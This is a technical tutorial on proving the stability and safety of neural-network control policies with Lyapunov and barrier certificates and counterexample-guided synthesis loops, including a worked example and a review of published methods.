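# Verifying neural control policies with counterexample-guided loops and neural certificates

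## What has to be proved about a neural policy

A neural control policy is a neural network that controls a physical system by turning measurements into commands, such as a motor torque, a thrust or a steering angle, many times a second. Engineers have used such networks to race drones and make two-legged robots walk. Testing shows only that a policy worked on the runs that were tried. Verifying it means proving mathematically that it keeps the system stable or safe from every starting state in a given set. A common way to do this is to find a certificate, a second function whose values satisfy a few inequalities at every state in a region. These inequalities imply that the property holds for all time. Today the certificate is often a neural network too, and counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS) searches for one by alternating between training and checking.

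### Policy, dynamics and closed loop

The state of a system is the list of numbers that, together with the control input, fixes what happens next. For a rigid pendulum with a motor at its pivot, two numbers are enough: the angle $\theta$ from upright and the angular velocity $\dot\theta$. The dynamics are the rule that turns state and input into the next state, or into the state's rate of change. Dawson, Gao and Fan (2022), in *Safe Control with Learned Certificates*, a survey of the field, use the pendulum as their first example. Its equation of motion is

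$$\ddot\theta = \frac{g}{L}\sin\theta - \frac{b}{mL^2}\,\dot\theta + \frac{1}{mL^2}\,u,$$

with mass $m$, length $L$, friction $b$, gravity $g$ and motor torque $u$. For a small positive $\theta$ the first term is positive: gravity pulls the pendulum further from upright, and it falls unless the motor pushes back.

A policy $\pi$ maps the state $x$ to the input, $u = \pi(x)$. Once it stands in the equation in place of $u$, the future depends on the state alone. Control theorists call the result the closed loop. In continuous time, where $f$ gives a rate of change, it reads

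$$\dot x(t) = f(x(t), \pi(x(t))),$$

and in discrete time, where $t$ counts steps and $f$ gives the next state,

$$x(t+1) = f(x(t), \pi(x(t))).$$

A trajectory is the curve or sequence of states that the closed loop produces from one starting state. The simplest way to convert the first form to the second is forward Euler integration, which adds the state's rate of change times a short time step to the current state. The result only approximates the pendulum, so a theorem about the discrete version does not necessarily hold for the pendulum itself.

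### What simulation leaves open

A simulation follows one starting state for a limited time, but the requirement covers a continuous region of starting states and usually has no time limit. Testing a grid with 100 values per coordinate takes 10,000 runs for the pendulum and $10^{24}$ for an aircraft model with 12 state variables, and the states between the grid points remain untested.

One could try to close those gaps by bounding how fast neighbouring trajectories separate. If one step stretches distances by at most a factor $L$, then $t$ steps stretch them by at most $L^t$, a bound that Bof, Carli and Schenato (2018) use in *Lyapunov Theory for Discrete Time Systems*. With $L = 1.1$, the factor after 100 steps is about 13,800, so the grid would have to be impractically fine, and no grid is fine enough for unlimited time.

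Training data have the same defect. They are isolated points in a dense space, which is why *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) calls for checking a learned function over the whole domain. Falsification, a cleverer search for failures, is useful because one failure is enough to disprove the claim that a policy always meets its specification. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) note in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* that it also handles larger systems and needs fewer assumptions than verification. But a search that finds no failures does not prove that none exist.

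### Stability, and the states it covers

An equilibrium $x^*$ is a state in which the closed loop remains if it starts there. For the pendulum, this is the upright position at rest, provided the policy outputs zero torque there. The equilibrium is stable if, for every distance $\epsilon > 0$, there is a distance $\delta > 0$ such that a trajectory starting within $\delta$ of $x^*$ stays within $\epsilon$ of it forever. It is asymptotically stable if, in addition, all trajectories that start close enough converge to it.

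Both halves matter. Imagine a policy that responds to a slight tilt by letting the pendulum fall all the way round and catching it on the far side. Every trajectory ends upright, yet the equilibrium is not stable, because a tiny tilt leads to a full swing. (Usage varies here: Dawson and colleagues apply "asymptotically stable" to the convergence half alone.)

Asymptotic stability guarantees convergence only from states close enough to $x^*$, and "close enough" could mean within a hundredth of a degree. An engineer needs to know the region of attraction, the set of all starting states from which the closed loop converges to $x^*$. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) treats an estimate of this region as a measure of how safe a learned policy is. The exact region usually cannot be determined, so proofs aim to show that a smaller set lies inside it.

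Such proofs also use forward invariance. A set is forward invariant if no trajectory that starts in it ever leaves. In discrete time, it is enough to check that $f(x,\pi(x))$ is in the set whenever $x$ is.

### The Lyapunov conditions

In his 1892 thesis, the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov found a way to prove stability without solving the equations of motion. A physical system that keeps losing energy must eventually come to rest. Lyapunov saw that the energy could be replaced by any function that is lowest at the resting point and keeps decreasing as the system moves toward it.

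In the form that Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) give in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a tutorial on one widely used checking tool, the conditions start from a forward invariant set $S$ containing the equilibrium. Let $S$ also be closed and bounded, and let $V$ be a continuous function on it with

$$V(x^*) = 0, \qquad V(x) > 0 \ \text{ for all other } x \in S.$$

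In discrete time the remaining condition is that, for some fixed $\kappa$ between 0 and 1,

$$V\big(f(x,\pi(x))\big) \le (1-\kappa)\,V(x) \quad \text{for all } x \in S.$$

In continuous time $V$ must be differentiable, and the condition becomes

$$\nabla V(x)\cdot f(x,\pi(x)) \le -\kappa\, V(x) \quad \text{for all } x \in S,$$

with $\kappa > 0$. The left side is the rate at which $V$ changes along the trajectory through $x$. If the conditions hold, all of $S$ lies in the region of attraction, and $V$ is a Lyapunov function for the closed loop.

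The discrete inequality covers a single step, yet it settles trajectories of any length. Take any start $x(0)$ in $S$. After one step $V$ has shrunk by at least the factor $1-\kappa$. The new state is still in $S$, because $S$ is forward invariant, so the inequality applies again, and then again. By induction,

$$V(x(t)) \le (1-\kappa)^t\, V(x(0)).$$

With $\kappa = 0.1$, $V$ is below one percent of its starting value after 44 steps. We still have to show that the state is near $x^*$ when $V$ is small. For any small ball around $x^*$, $V$ is continuous and positive on the part of $S$ outside the ball, so it has a positive minimum there. Once $V(x(t))$ drops below that minimum, the trajectory must be inside the ball, and it stays there because $V$ never rises. Since this holds for every such ball, the trajectory converges to $x^*$. The argument doesn't require computing any trajectories. It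 also works in continuous time, with $e^{-\kappa t}$ in place of $(1-\kappa)^t$.

Bof and colleagues prove a version that requires only that $V$ decrease at every step, by any amount. A decreasing sequence need not approach zero (for example, $1 + 1/t$ stays above 1), so the proof also relies on continuity and boundedness. Suppose $V$ converged to some $c > 0$ along a trajectory. The trajectory would then stay in a closed, bounded shell that excludes the equilibrium. By continuity, the one-step decrease in $V$ has a positive minimum $\gamma$ on that shell, so $V$ would eventually fall below $c$, which is a contradiction. If $V$ is only required not to increase, the equilibrium is stable but trajectories need not converge to it.

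The forward invariance of $S$ is as important as the inequality. If the inequality holds only inside some box and a trajectory can leave the box, the induction fails once the trajectory leaves. Sublevel sets, the states where $V$ lies below a chosen threshold, are natural candidates for $S$ because a decreasing $V$ cannot rise above the threshold.

Safety requires that the trajectory never enter a set of unsafe states, whether or not it converges. A barrier function $h$ proves this with a boundary that trajectories cannot cross. In the convention of Dawson and colleagues, $h$ is at most zero on all starting states and positive on all unsafe ones, and along the closed loop $dh/dt \le -\gamma h$ for some $\gamma > 0$. On the boundary, where $h = 0$, this condition prevents $h$ from increasing, so the set $h \le 0$ is forward invariant. (Li and colleagues use the opposite sign.) A Lyapunov function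 already supplies such barriers through its sublevel sets. For random systems, the certificates are supermartingales, whose expected next value never exceeds the present one.

### Why the certificate is a network

For a long time people made Lyapunov functions by hand, usually from the physics. Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, describes them as bespoke energy functions. The pendulum shows how far this goes. Suppose an engineer chooses the torque $u = -2mgL\sin\theta$. It reverses the sign of the gravity term, so the pendulum behaves about the upright position as an ordinary one does when it hangs, and its energy is

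$$V = \tfrac12 mL^2\dot\theta^2 + mgL(1-\cos\theta).$$

A short calculation gives $\dot V = -b\dot\theta^2$. Even in this simple case, $\dot V = 0$ at the end of each swing, where $\dot\theta = 0$, so the strict conditions fail there and the proof of convergence also needs LaSalle's theorem. When a trained network replaces the formula for $u$, the terms no longer cancel and there is no energy expression to write down.

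We often know that a Lyapunov function exists. For smooth discrete-time systems that converge exponentially fast near the equilibrium, Bof and colleagues construct one by summing the squared distances from the equilibrium over the next $N$ steps, for a large enough $N$. But this formula contains the system's trajectories, which Lyapunov's method was meant to avoid.

Automatic methods work well for restricted systems. Stable linear dynamics $x(t+1) = Ax(t)$ always have a quadratic function $V(x) = x^\top P x$, and $P$ can be found by solving one matrix equation. For polynomial dynamics, sum-of-squares programming searches for a polynomial $V$ such that $V$ and $-\dot V$ are sums of squared polynomials and so cannot be negative. This search is a convex optimisation problem, which computers solve reliably. But Dawson and colleagues point out that the computation required grows exponentially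 with the degree of the polynomials, and that the problem is no longer convex when one searches for the policy and the certificate together. Closed loops that contain a neural network are also generally not polynomial.

A stable system may also have no polynomial Lyapunov function. Consider $\dot x = -x + xy$, $\dot y = -y$. Every trajectory converges to the origin, as the Lyapunov function $V = \log(1+x^2) + y^2$ proves. No polynomial of any degree can prove this, and *On Algebraic Proofs of Stability for Homogeneous Vector Fields* (2018) shows that no ratio of polynomials can either. The obstacle is how much $x$ can grow before it decays, which is about 810-fold when $y$ starts at 10. This matters less in practice because verification takes place in a bounded box. There, polynomial systems with exponential convergence near the equilibrium do have polynomial Lyapunov functions, according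 to a theorem of Peet that *Stability of Polynomial Differential Equations* (2013) reports. Without exponential convergence, a polynomial Lyapunov function may not exist even near the equilibrium. *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Planar Homogeneous Polynomial Vector Field* (2026) gives a stable cubic system in two variables that has no real-analytic Lyapunov function even close to the origin. This rules out both polynomials and networks of tanh units, since both are analytic.

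The case for networks is largely practical. Large enough networks and polynomials of high enough degree can both approximate any continuous function on a bounded region, but Dawson and colleagues prefer networks because, in their experience, networks scale much better. Networks also work with any dynamics that a computer can evaluate, and the same gradient descent can train the policy and certificate together. But training does not guarantee that the inequalities hold, so someone has to check them afterwards.

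### Two other routes to a proof

Reachability analysis pushes the whole set of starting states through the closed loop, step by step. Computing the exact sets is intractable, so at each step the tool computes a simpler set, such as a box, that is guaranteed to contain every reachable state. If none of these sets touches an unsafe state, the system is safe up to the last step. This doesn't require a search for a certificate, but it guarantees nothing beyond that horizon. If one of the sets does touch an unsafe state, the result is inconclusive, because the overlap may consist of states the system never reaches. The excess also accumulates, because a box around a rotating set has to be larger than the set, and the next step starts from the box. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) compares its own tool with five others on 12 benchmark problems with horizons of 10 to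 50 steps. The requirement was true in eight of them. The paper's tool proved six of the eight, the most of any tool, but none of those six had more than six state variables, and no tool handled a 12-variable quadrotor.

Finite abstraction instead represents the system as a graph. It divides the state space into cells, draws an arrow wherever the system might move from one cell to another, and uses a model checker, a program that explores the graph exhaustively. This can check complex requirements about the order of events. But the number of cells multiplies with every state variable, as the grid points did above, and Abate presents certificates as a way to avoid this growth. Manganaris and colleagues rank abstraction as the most formal and least scalable of the three routes, reachability as intermediate, and certificates as the most scalable and most specific. This specificity is a drawback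 because a certificate proves only the property its inequalities encode.

### Sound and complete checking

The remaining task is to decide whether an inequality holds at every state in a region, which is done by a program called the verifier. A verifier is sound if it never accepts a false inequality. It is complete if it also settles every case, by proving the inequality when it is true and finding a counterexample, a concrete state that violates it, when it is false.

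A proof requires a sound verifier, but completeness is a matter of degree. A program that computes a guaranteed lower bound for a quantity over a box, and accepts only if the bound is positive, is sound. It is incomplete because a negative bound may only mean that the bound was loose. Splitting the box and repeating the computation on each part tightens the bounds. Li and colleagues call the version with splitting complete, though it can still return "unknown" under a time limit. The Lyapunov inequality is hard to verify this way because both sides are zero at the equilibrium, which leaves no margin for a loose bound. Tools therefore allow a small tolerance there or exclude a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium.

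A counterexample from the verifier shows only that the candidate $V$ violates the Lyapunov conditions. These conditions are sufficient for stability, but failing them with one $V$ doesn't show that the policy is unstable. A different $V$ may still prove it stable.

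## The counterexample-guided loop, step by step

When a verifier rejects a candidate certificate, it returns a state where the candidate violates a required inequality. Any valid certificate must satisfy the inequality at that state, so CEGIS adds the state to the training set and retrains the candidate. The loop repeats until the verifier proves that the candidate has no violations.

### The problem as a formula

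Let $\theta$ be the parameters of the certificate $V_\theta$ (its weights, if it is a network) and $X$ the region of interest. Let $\varphi(\theta,x)$ stand for the statement that all the required inequalities hold at the state $x$. For a discrete-time Lyapunov function and a given policy, $\varphi(\theta,x)$ means

$$V_\theta(x) > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad V_\theta\big(f(x,\pi(x))\big) \le (1-\kappa)\,V_\theta(x)$$

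at every $x$ other than the equilibrium. The task is then to establish

$$\exists\,\theta \;\; \forall x \in X:\ \varphi(\theta,x),$$

that is, there exist parameters such that for all states the inequalities hold. If the search covers the policy as well, $\theta$ includes the policy's weights.

The difficulty comes from having both quantifiers at once. With $\theta$ fixed, only a question about states remains, and a verifier can work on it. With a finite list of states fixed, only a list of conditions on $\theta$ remains, and this is an ordinary training problem. CEGIS therefore replaces "all states" by a finite set $S = \{x_1,\dots,x_k\}$ and solves

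$$\exists\,\theta:\ \varphi(\theta,x_1) \wedge \varphi(\theta,x_2) \wedge \dots \wedge \varphi(\theta,x_k),$$

where $\wedge$ means "and". It then checks the answer on all of $X$ and enlarges $S$ if the check fails:

1. Choose a finite set $S$ of states in $X$, for example random samples or the corners of the box.
2. The learner searches for parameters $\theta$ such that $\varphi(\theta,x)$ holds at every $x$ in $S$. If no such parameters exist, the loop stops and reports failure.
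3. The verifier holds $\theta$ fixed and searches all of $X$ for a state at which $\varphi(\theta,x)$ is false.
4. If the verifier proves that there is no such state, the loop stops and returns $V_\theta$ as a certificate.
5. Otherwise the verifier returns a counterexample. The loop adds it to $S$ and goes back to step 2.

The learner sends the verifier only a list of numbers, $\theta$. The verifier returns only one or more states, with no indication of how $\theta$ should change. Because the two parts exchange so little, it is easy to replace either one without changing the other.

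The guarantee depends entirely on step 4. A poor learner can slow the loop, but it cannot make a sound verifier accept a false certificate. If the learner always finds parameters that satisfy every condition in $S$, it never proposes a rejected candidate again, and each counterexample also rules out all the untried parameters that fail at the same state. A random sample usually rules out far fewer, because most states already satisfy the inequalities once training has gone reasonably well.

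A failure in step 2 can also show that the chosen family of functions contains no certificate. If the learner can decide the finite problem exactly and finds that no $\theta$ satisfies the conditions on $S$, then no $\theta$ satisfies them on all of $X$ either. Gradient descent cannot establish this, because it may get stuck even when suitable parameters exist.

### A worked example

A system with one state variable is enough to show the loop at work. Let the next state be $x + u$, and let the policy be the small network

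$$\pi(x) = -2.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + 1.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x),$$

where $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0,z)$. For positive $x$ the next state is $x - 2.5x = -1.5x$. For negative $x$ it is $x - 1.5x = -0.5x$. A trajectory from 1 visits $-1.5$, $0.75$, $-1.125$ and $0.5625$: it changes sign at each step and shrinks by a quarter every two steps. The closed loop is stable, but the distance from zero grows on every other step.

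The candidate certificate is another small network,

$$V(x) = a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + b\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x),$$

with $a$ and $b$ positive. So $V$ is $a$ times the distance from zero on the right and $b$ times the distance on the left. We require $V$ to fall at every step from a nonzero state.

The loop starts with $a = b = 1$, which makes $V$ the plain distance. The verifier returns the counterexample $x = 1$, where $V$ rises from 1 to 1.5 at the next state. The learner raises $a$ too far, to 2.2. $V$ now falls from 2.2 to 1.5 at $x = 1$, but the verifier finds a new counterexample at $x = -1$. The next state from there is $0.5$, and $V$ rises from 1 to 1.1. Training on both points gives $a = 1.75$.

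| Round | $a$ | $b$ | State | $V$ now | $V$ next | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | $x=1$ | 1 | 1.5 | counterexample |
| 2 | 2.2 | 1 | $x=-1$ | 1 | 1.1 | counterexample |
| 3 | 1.75 | 1 | every $x>0$ | $1.75x$ | $1.5x$ | falls by 14.3% |
| 3 | 1.75 | 1 | every $x<0$ | $-x$ | $-0.875x$ | falls by 12.5% |

The last two rows are a proof because each covers a whole half-line of states. On $x > 0$ the policy, the dynamics and $V$ are all linear, and $V$ changes by $(1.5b - a)x$ in one step, so the sign of $1.5b - a$ determines whether $V$ decreases at every state there. On $x < 0$ the change is $(0.5a - b)|x|$, so only the sign of $0.5a - b$ matters. The Lyapunov inequality therefore holds everywhere with $\kappa = 0.125$.

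These two coefficients also show that the first counterexample ruled out every pair with $a/b \le 1.5$ and the second ruled out every pair with $a/b \ge 2$. Any ratio strictly between 1.5 and 2 works. The best is $\sqrt3$, for which $V$ falls by 13.4% at every step. A counterexample at $x = 0.01$ or $x = 40$ would have given the same constraint as one at $x = 1$, because everything scales with $x$.

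Keeping the old counterexamples helps prevent the loop from repeating itself. If the learner had trained in the third round on $x = -1$ alone, it could have lowered $a$ back to 1. The verifier would then have returned $x = 1$ again, and the loop could have cycled forever.

If the learner can also change the policy, it can remove the first counterexample without changing $V$. When it reduces the gain from 2.5 to 1.5, a positive state $x$ moves to $-0.5x$, and the original $V$ with $a = b = 1$ halves at every step.

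### From program sketches to Lyapunov functions

CEGIS comes from program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs that provably meet a specification. In 2006 Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues, in *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs*, described a language in which the programmer writes a "sketch", a program with some constants left as holes. The compiler has to fill the holes so that the program agrees with a slower reference version on every input. With $c$ for the contents of the holes, $P$ for the reference program and $S(x,c)$ for the completed sketch's output, the problem is

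$$\exists\,c \;\; \forall x:\ P(x) = S(x,c).$$

This has the same form as the certificate problem, with program inputs in place of states.

*Program sketching* (Solar-Lezama, 2012) gives a minimal example in which the synthesizer must find a constant $c$ such that $c \cdot x = x + x$ for every $x$. Suppose the first test input is 0. Every constant passes, so the synthesizer might propose 5. The checker then returns a counterexample such as $x = 1$, where $5 \cdot 1 = 5$ but $1 + 1 = 2$. This single counterexample rules out every constant except 2.

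The 2006 system used two SAT solvers, programs that decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula. One found hole contents that worked on the inputs collected so far, and the other searched for an input on which they failed. The loop had to end because a program with $m$ input bits has only $2^m$ inputs, and it usually took far fewer rounds than that. For a program that reverses the bits of a 64-bit word, the solvers found 522 unknown bits in 59 rounds, although there are about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ possible inputs. Across the benchmarks, Solar-Lezama and colleagues found that the number of rounds grew roughly in proportion to the number of unknown bits, not the number of inputs.

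The loop relies on what Solar-Lezama calls an empirical hypothesis, that for most sketches a small set of inputs covers all the corner cases, so only a correct program can pass them all. For part of the AES encryption cipher, the tool found more than 1,000 32-bit constants after trying about 600 candidates. This isn't guaranteed in general, and for some sketches the loop has to go through every input. In control, a region of real-valued states is infinite, so there isn't even a worst-case limit on the number of rounds.

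Control researchers had already used similar loops. Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan (2015), in *Counterexample Guided Synthesis of Switched Controllers for Reach-While-Stay Properties*, credit Topcu and colleagues (2007) and Kapinski and colleagues (2014) with versions that used simulations to search for Lyapunov functions. They extended CEGIS to control Lyapunov functions, which satisfy a weaker condition than ordinary Lyapunov functions because the function only has to decrease under at least one available input at each state. The controller picks such an input. In their systems, the input is a choice among a few modes, such as the positions of a switch.

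They looked for $V$ in the form

$$V_c(x) = c_1 g_1(x) + \dots + c_r g_r(x),$$

where the $g_j$ are fixed terms such as $x_1^2$ or $x_1x_2$ and the coefficients $c_j$ are unknown. The terms may be nonlinear in $x$, but once $x$ is a known state they are just numbers, and the conditions on $c$ become linear inequalities joined by "and" and "or". The solver Z3 can decide such combinations exactly, so it served as the learner. For the nonlinear question about states they used dReal, a solver whose "no solution" answers are reliable but whose counterexamples may be slightly off.

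The first attempt failed on most of the benchmarks. The solvers kept returning counterexamples and candidates close to earlier ones, so the loop needed too many rounds. Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan fixed this by first searching for a state that violates the inequality by a wide margin, which rules out more candidates, and then reducing the margin when no such state exists. With this change, they report success on 18 of 20 benchmarks with up to six state variables, although their results table lists three as unsolved after an hour.

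Later in 2015, the same authors' *Counter-Example Guided Synthesis of Control Lyapunov Functions for Switched Systems* replaced dReal with a convex relaxation, an easier problem whose solution also settles the original one if the result is favorable. This cut the time for one six-variable problem from about 50 minutes to 9 seconds and solved a nine-variable problem on which dReal had timed out. The relaxation is looser, so it failed on one two-variable problem that dReal had handled. The paper also acknowledges that its floating-point calculations are open to numerical error, so its proofs are weaker than an exact solver's. A third paper, *A Counter-Example Guided Framework for Robust Synthesis of Switched Systems* (2015), extended the loop to barrier functions, disturbances and non-polynomial dynamics.

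The "or" over possible inputs made the learner's problem hard. Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan (2018), in *Learning Control Lyapunov Functions from Counterexamples and Demonstrations*, removed it by adding a third part, a demonstrator. This is an existing controller that supplies one input $u$ for each counterexample $x$. In their experiments it was a model predictive controller, which plans a sequence of inputs by numerical optimisation and uses only the first. Each counterexample then contributes two linear inequalities,

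$$V_c(x) > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \nabla V_c(x)\cdot f(x,u) < 0,$$

and each inequality cuts the set of remaining coefficients with a flat plane. In the worked example above, the counterexamples cut the $(a,b)$ plane along the lines $a = 1.5b$ and $a = 2b$ in the same way. If the learner always proposes a point near the centre of what remains, each round removes a substantial share of it, which gives a bound on the number of rounds.

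An unreliable demonstrator can make the search fail, but it cannot lead to a false certificate, because the verifier checks every candidate against the dynamics. In one example, the method found a quadratic $V$ with ten coefficients for a system with four state variables, a cart on a spring with a rotating arm inside. The resulting controller needed much less computation to run than the predictive one. Its guarantee applies to a model that replaces the sine of the arm's angle with a cubic polynomial.

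### The first neural versions

If $V$ is a neural network instead of a weighted sum of fixed terms, the inequalities at each known state are no longer linear in the weights. The remaining candidates therefore don't form a polyhedron, and the learner has to use gradient descent. The loop no longer has a bound on the number of rounds, and it can't prove that the family contains no certificate. The advantage is that nobody has to choose the terms of $V$ in advance.

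Chang, Roohi and Gao (2019), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, trained a control function and a Lyapunov network together in continuous time. The network had two layers of tanh units, because the method needs a smooth $V$ to compute $\nabla V$. The learner minimised what they call the Lyapunov risk over $N$ states,

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \Big(\max(0,-V(x_i)) + \max\big(0,\nabla V(x_i)\cdot f(x_i,u(x_i))\big)\Big) + V(0)^2 .$$

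The first term penalises states where $V$ is negative, the second penalises states where $V$ increases, and the last penalises a nonzero value of $V$ at the equilibrium, which is the origin. A true Lyapunov function has zero risk, but a function with zero risk may not be a Lyapunov function, because the sum covers only the sampled states.

For the check they gave dReal the negated conditions: find a state in the domain with

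$$\textstyle\sum_i x_i^2 \ge \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad \big(V(x)\le 0 \ \text{ or }\ \nabla V(x)\cdot f(x,u(x)) \ge 0\big).$$

They call this part a falsifier, but it is a sound verifier, because if dReal returns that the formula has no solution, there is none. A spurious counterexample only adds a training point. The condition with $\varepsilon$ excludes a small ball around the equilibrium, so the check establishes nothing inside it. By this formula, the reported values of $\varepsilon$ between 0.01 and 0.04 correspond to balls of radius 0.1 to 0.2. The paper's listing of the algorithm calls $\varepsilon$ itself the radius, which would make the balls smaller.

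Chang and colleagues note that the control function was almost always linear in practice, and that training it from random values worked badly. They started it from the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), while the Lyapunov network could start from random weights. LQR is the standard linear controller computed from a linear approximation of the dynamics near the equilibrium. To obtain larger regions of attraction, they added to the risk a term that controls how fast $V$ grows with distance from the equilibrium.

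The experiments covered four systems: an inverted pendulum, a vehicle following a circular path, a hovering ducted fan with six state variables, and a two-link balancing robot with four. The loop took between 430 iterations for the pendulum and 4,000 for the robot. Training took 93% to 99% of the running time, so the solver was not the bottleneck for systems of this size. For the fan and the robot, however, the conditions were relaxed slightly after training had converged, to keep dReal from running into numerical problems.

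The comparison with older methods made the paper influential, but not all of its numbers are directly comparable. For the pendulum, dReal confirmed the inequalities on a ball of radius 6, while sum-of-squares programming gave an ellipse with diameters 1.75 and 1.2, and LQR gave one with diameters 6 and 0.1. The ball is where the inequalities hold, whereas the ellipses are estimates of regions of attraction. When the paper compares regions of attraction with each other, it reports gains of 300% to 600% over LQR across its examples. Its plots also show trajectories leaving the sum-of-squares region, although the text says that the sum-of-squares function passed dReal's check. Trajectories cannot leave a sublevel set that lies inside a verified domain, so the plot and the check must concern different sets or different closed loops.

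Abate, Ahmed and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks*, obtained a stronger guarantee for a narrower problem. They considered only fixed closed loops with polynomial dynamics, so there was no policy to train. Their networks used polynomial activations ($\sigma(z) = z^2$ in the experiments) and no constant terms, which ensures that $V(0) = 0$. Everything in the formula is then a polynomial, so Z3 can decide it exactly. Its counterexamples are always genuine, and the check doesn't have to exclude a ball around the equilibrium. The method therefore proves full asymptotic stability, whereas the earlier method proves only what Abate and colleagues call practical stability.

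Their illustrated run uses the system $\dot x = -x + xy$, $\dot y = -y$, the stable system from the previous section that has no polynomial Lyapunov function on the whole plane. The domain is a disc of radius 100. With two hidden units and both output weights set to 1, the candidate is

$$V(x,y) = (w_1x + w_2y)^2 + (w_3x + w_4y)^2 .$$

The learner first fits the four weights to a random set of states. Z3 finds a state in the disc where $V$ does not decrease, and the learner retrains with that state included. The second candidate fails at a different state. The third passes, so the run succeeds after three iterations.

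Like Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan, they found that counterexamples returned one at a time tend to come in long runs of near-copies, so they added 20 random points from the neighbourhood of each one. These points may already satisfy the inequalities, but they keep the learner from adjusting $V$ at only one spot.

Larger domains were harder. With two hidden units, the search took 0.06 seconds for a radius of 10 and 48 seconds for a radius of 200, and it timed out at 500. With 50 units, it finished in 12 seconds at radius 500. The wider network cannot represent more functions, because a sum of squares of linear terms in two variables is a quadratic form however many terms it has. The extra units must therefore have made training easier. Networks with two hidden layers can represent more functions, but they almost always timed out at radius 100 and above.

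Abate and colleagues also compared methods on four polynomial systems, restricted to states with no negative coordinates. Their method verified domains of radius 100 to 1,000. The method of Chang and colleagues succeeded up to radius 1, outside a ball of radius 0.1, and timed out on anything larger. A sum-of-squares toolbox, with Z3 checking its output, reached 800 on the first system, where Abate and colleagues' method reached 500, but only 25 on the second, and it timed out on the other two. Polynomial problems suit a solver like Z3, and the comparison did not test systems with sines, such as a pendulum or a robot arm, which the method of Chang and colleagues can also handle. Abate describes how the group later turned the loop into a software tool, FOSSIL, and how Edwards and colleagues extended it to train a controller together with the certificate, so the closed loop no longer had to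 be fixed in advance.

One can find a certificate for the disc of radius 100 by hand. Take $V = x^2 + 2500y^2$. Its rate of change is

$$\dot V = 2x^2(y-1) - 5000y^2 .$$

For $y \le 1$ this expression is negative everywhere except at the origin. For $y > 1$, the ratio $(y-1)/y^2$ is at most $1/4$, and $x^2$ is less than $10{,}000$ inside the disc, so the first term is smaller than $5000y^2$. The inequalities therefore hold on the whole disc. But the largest sublevel set of this $V$ that fits inside the disc is a thin ellipse that extends to $x = \pm100$ but only to $y = \pm2$. A trajectory that starts in the disc but outside the ellipse may leave the disc, where the proof does not apply.

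## From a verified inequality to a guaranteed set of starting states

A proof that $V$ decreases at every state in a box guarantees convergence only from a smaller set of starting states whose trajectories never leave the box. The choice of that set determines how useful the certificate is and how much the verifier has to prove.

### Why the box itself is not safe

In the one-dimensional example, $V(x) = 1.75\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ decreases at every nonzero state, including those in the box $B = [-2,2]$. The state after 1.9 is $-2.85$, which lies outside $B$, but the trajectory comes back because the inequality holds on the whole line. Suppose instead that every state outside $B$ doubled at each step. A check of $B$ would still succeed, but the trajectory from 1.9 would go through $-2.85$, $-5.7$ and $-11.4$ and never return.

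### The older two-step method

The usual remedy is to prove that $V$ decreases on all of $B$, then find the smallest value of $V$ on the boundary of $B$ and keep only the states in $B$ where $V$ is lower. These states form the largest sublevel set that fits inside $B$. In continuous time, a trajectory that starts in this set cannot leave it, because it would have to cross the boundary of $B$, where $V$ is higher than at the start. In the example, $V(-2) = 2$ and $V(2) = 3.5$, so the method keeps the states with $V < 2$, which is the interval $(-2, 1.14)$.

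In discrete time, a trajectory can jump over the boundary without landing on it. If $V$ is a network trained only on the box, its values outside are arbitrary, and a step may land at an outside state where $V$ happens to be low. In *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems*, Wu, Kantaros and colleagues (2023) prevent this by computing how far a single step from the box can reach and minimising $V$ over the whole shell between the box and that distance. From a state where $V$ is below this minimum, a step cannot land in the shell, because $V$ would have to rise, or beyond it, because no step reaches that far. In the example, one step reaches no farther than $-3$, and the minimum over $2 \le |x| \le 3$ is still 2. *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Piecewise Affine Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2020) likewise defines $V$ on a set that contains the box and all its successor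 states.

*Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025) still uses the two-step method. It solves one convex problem to find a $V$ that decreases on a chosen set, then a second to find the largest sublevel set of $V$ inside that set.

### Requiring decrease only below a threshold

The first step proves more than the second step uses. Every state outside the final sublevel set had to satisfy the inequality, although the certificate promises nothing about it. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, put the threshold into the condition itself. Write $x^+ = f(x,\pi(x))$ for the next state, and let $V$ be zero at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere, which they ensure through the formula for $V$. The verifier then has to prove, for some $\rho > 0$, that every $x$ in $B$ satisfies

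$$V(x) \ge \rho \quad\text{or}\quad \Big( V(x^+) \le (1-\kappa)\,V(x) \ \text{ and } \ x^+ \in B \Big).$$

The guaranteed set is $S = \{x \in B : V(x) < \rho\}$. To see why, take any $x$ in $S$. The first alternative is false there, so the second must hold. The next state is therefore in $B$, and

$$V(x^+) \le (1-\kappa)\,V(x) \le V(x) < \rho,$$

so the next state is in $S$ too. Hence $S$ is forward invariant, the Lyapunov inequality holds throughout it, and every trajectory that starts in $S$ converges to the equilibrium. (The Lyapunov theorem needs a closed set. For a start with $V(x) = c < \rho$, the states in $B$ with $V \le c$ form one, and the same argument shows that it is invariant.)

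This condition is easier to prove because the verifier can skip any part of the box where $V \ge \rho$ without checking the dynamics. For a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, with six state variables, the method worked only with this easier condition. When Yang and colleagues required decrease on the whole box, a gradient search kept finding counterexamples throughout training, so they never had a candidate worth verifying. They attribute this to the size of the box, which in six dimensions easily includes states that the policy cannot bring back.

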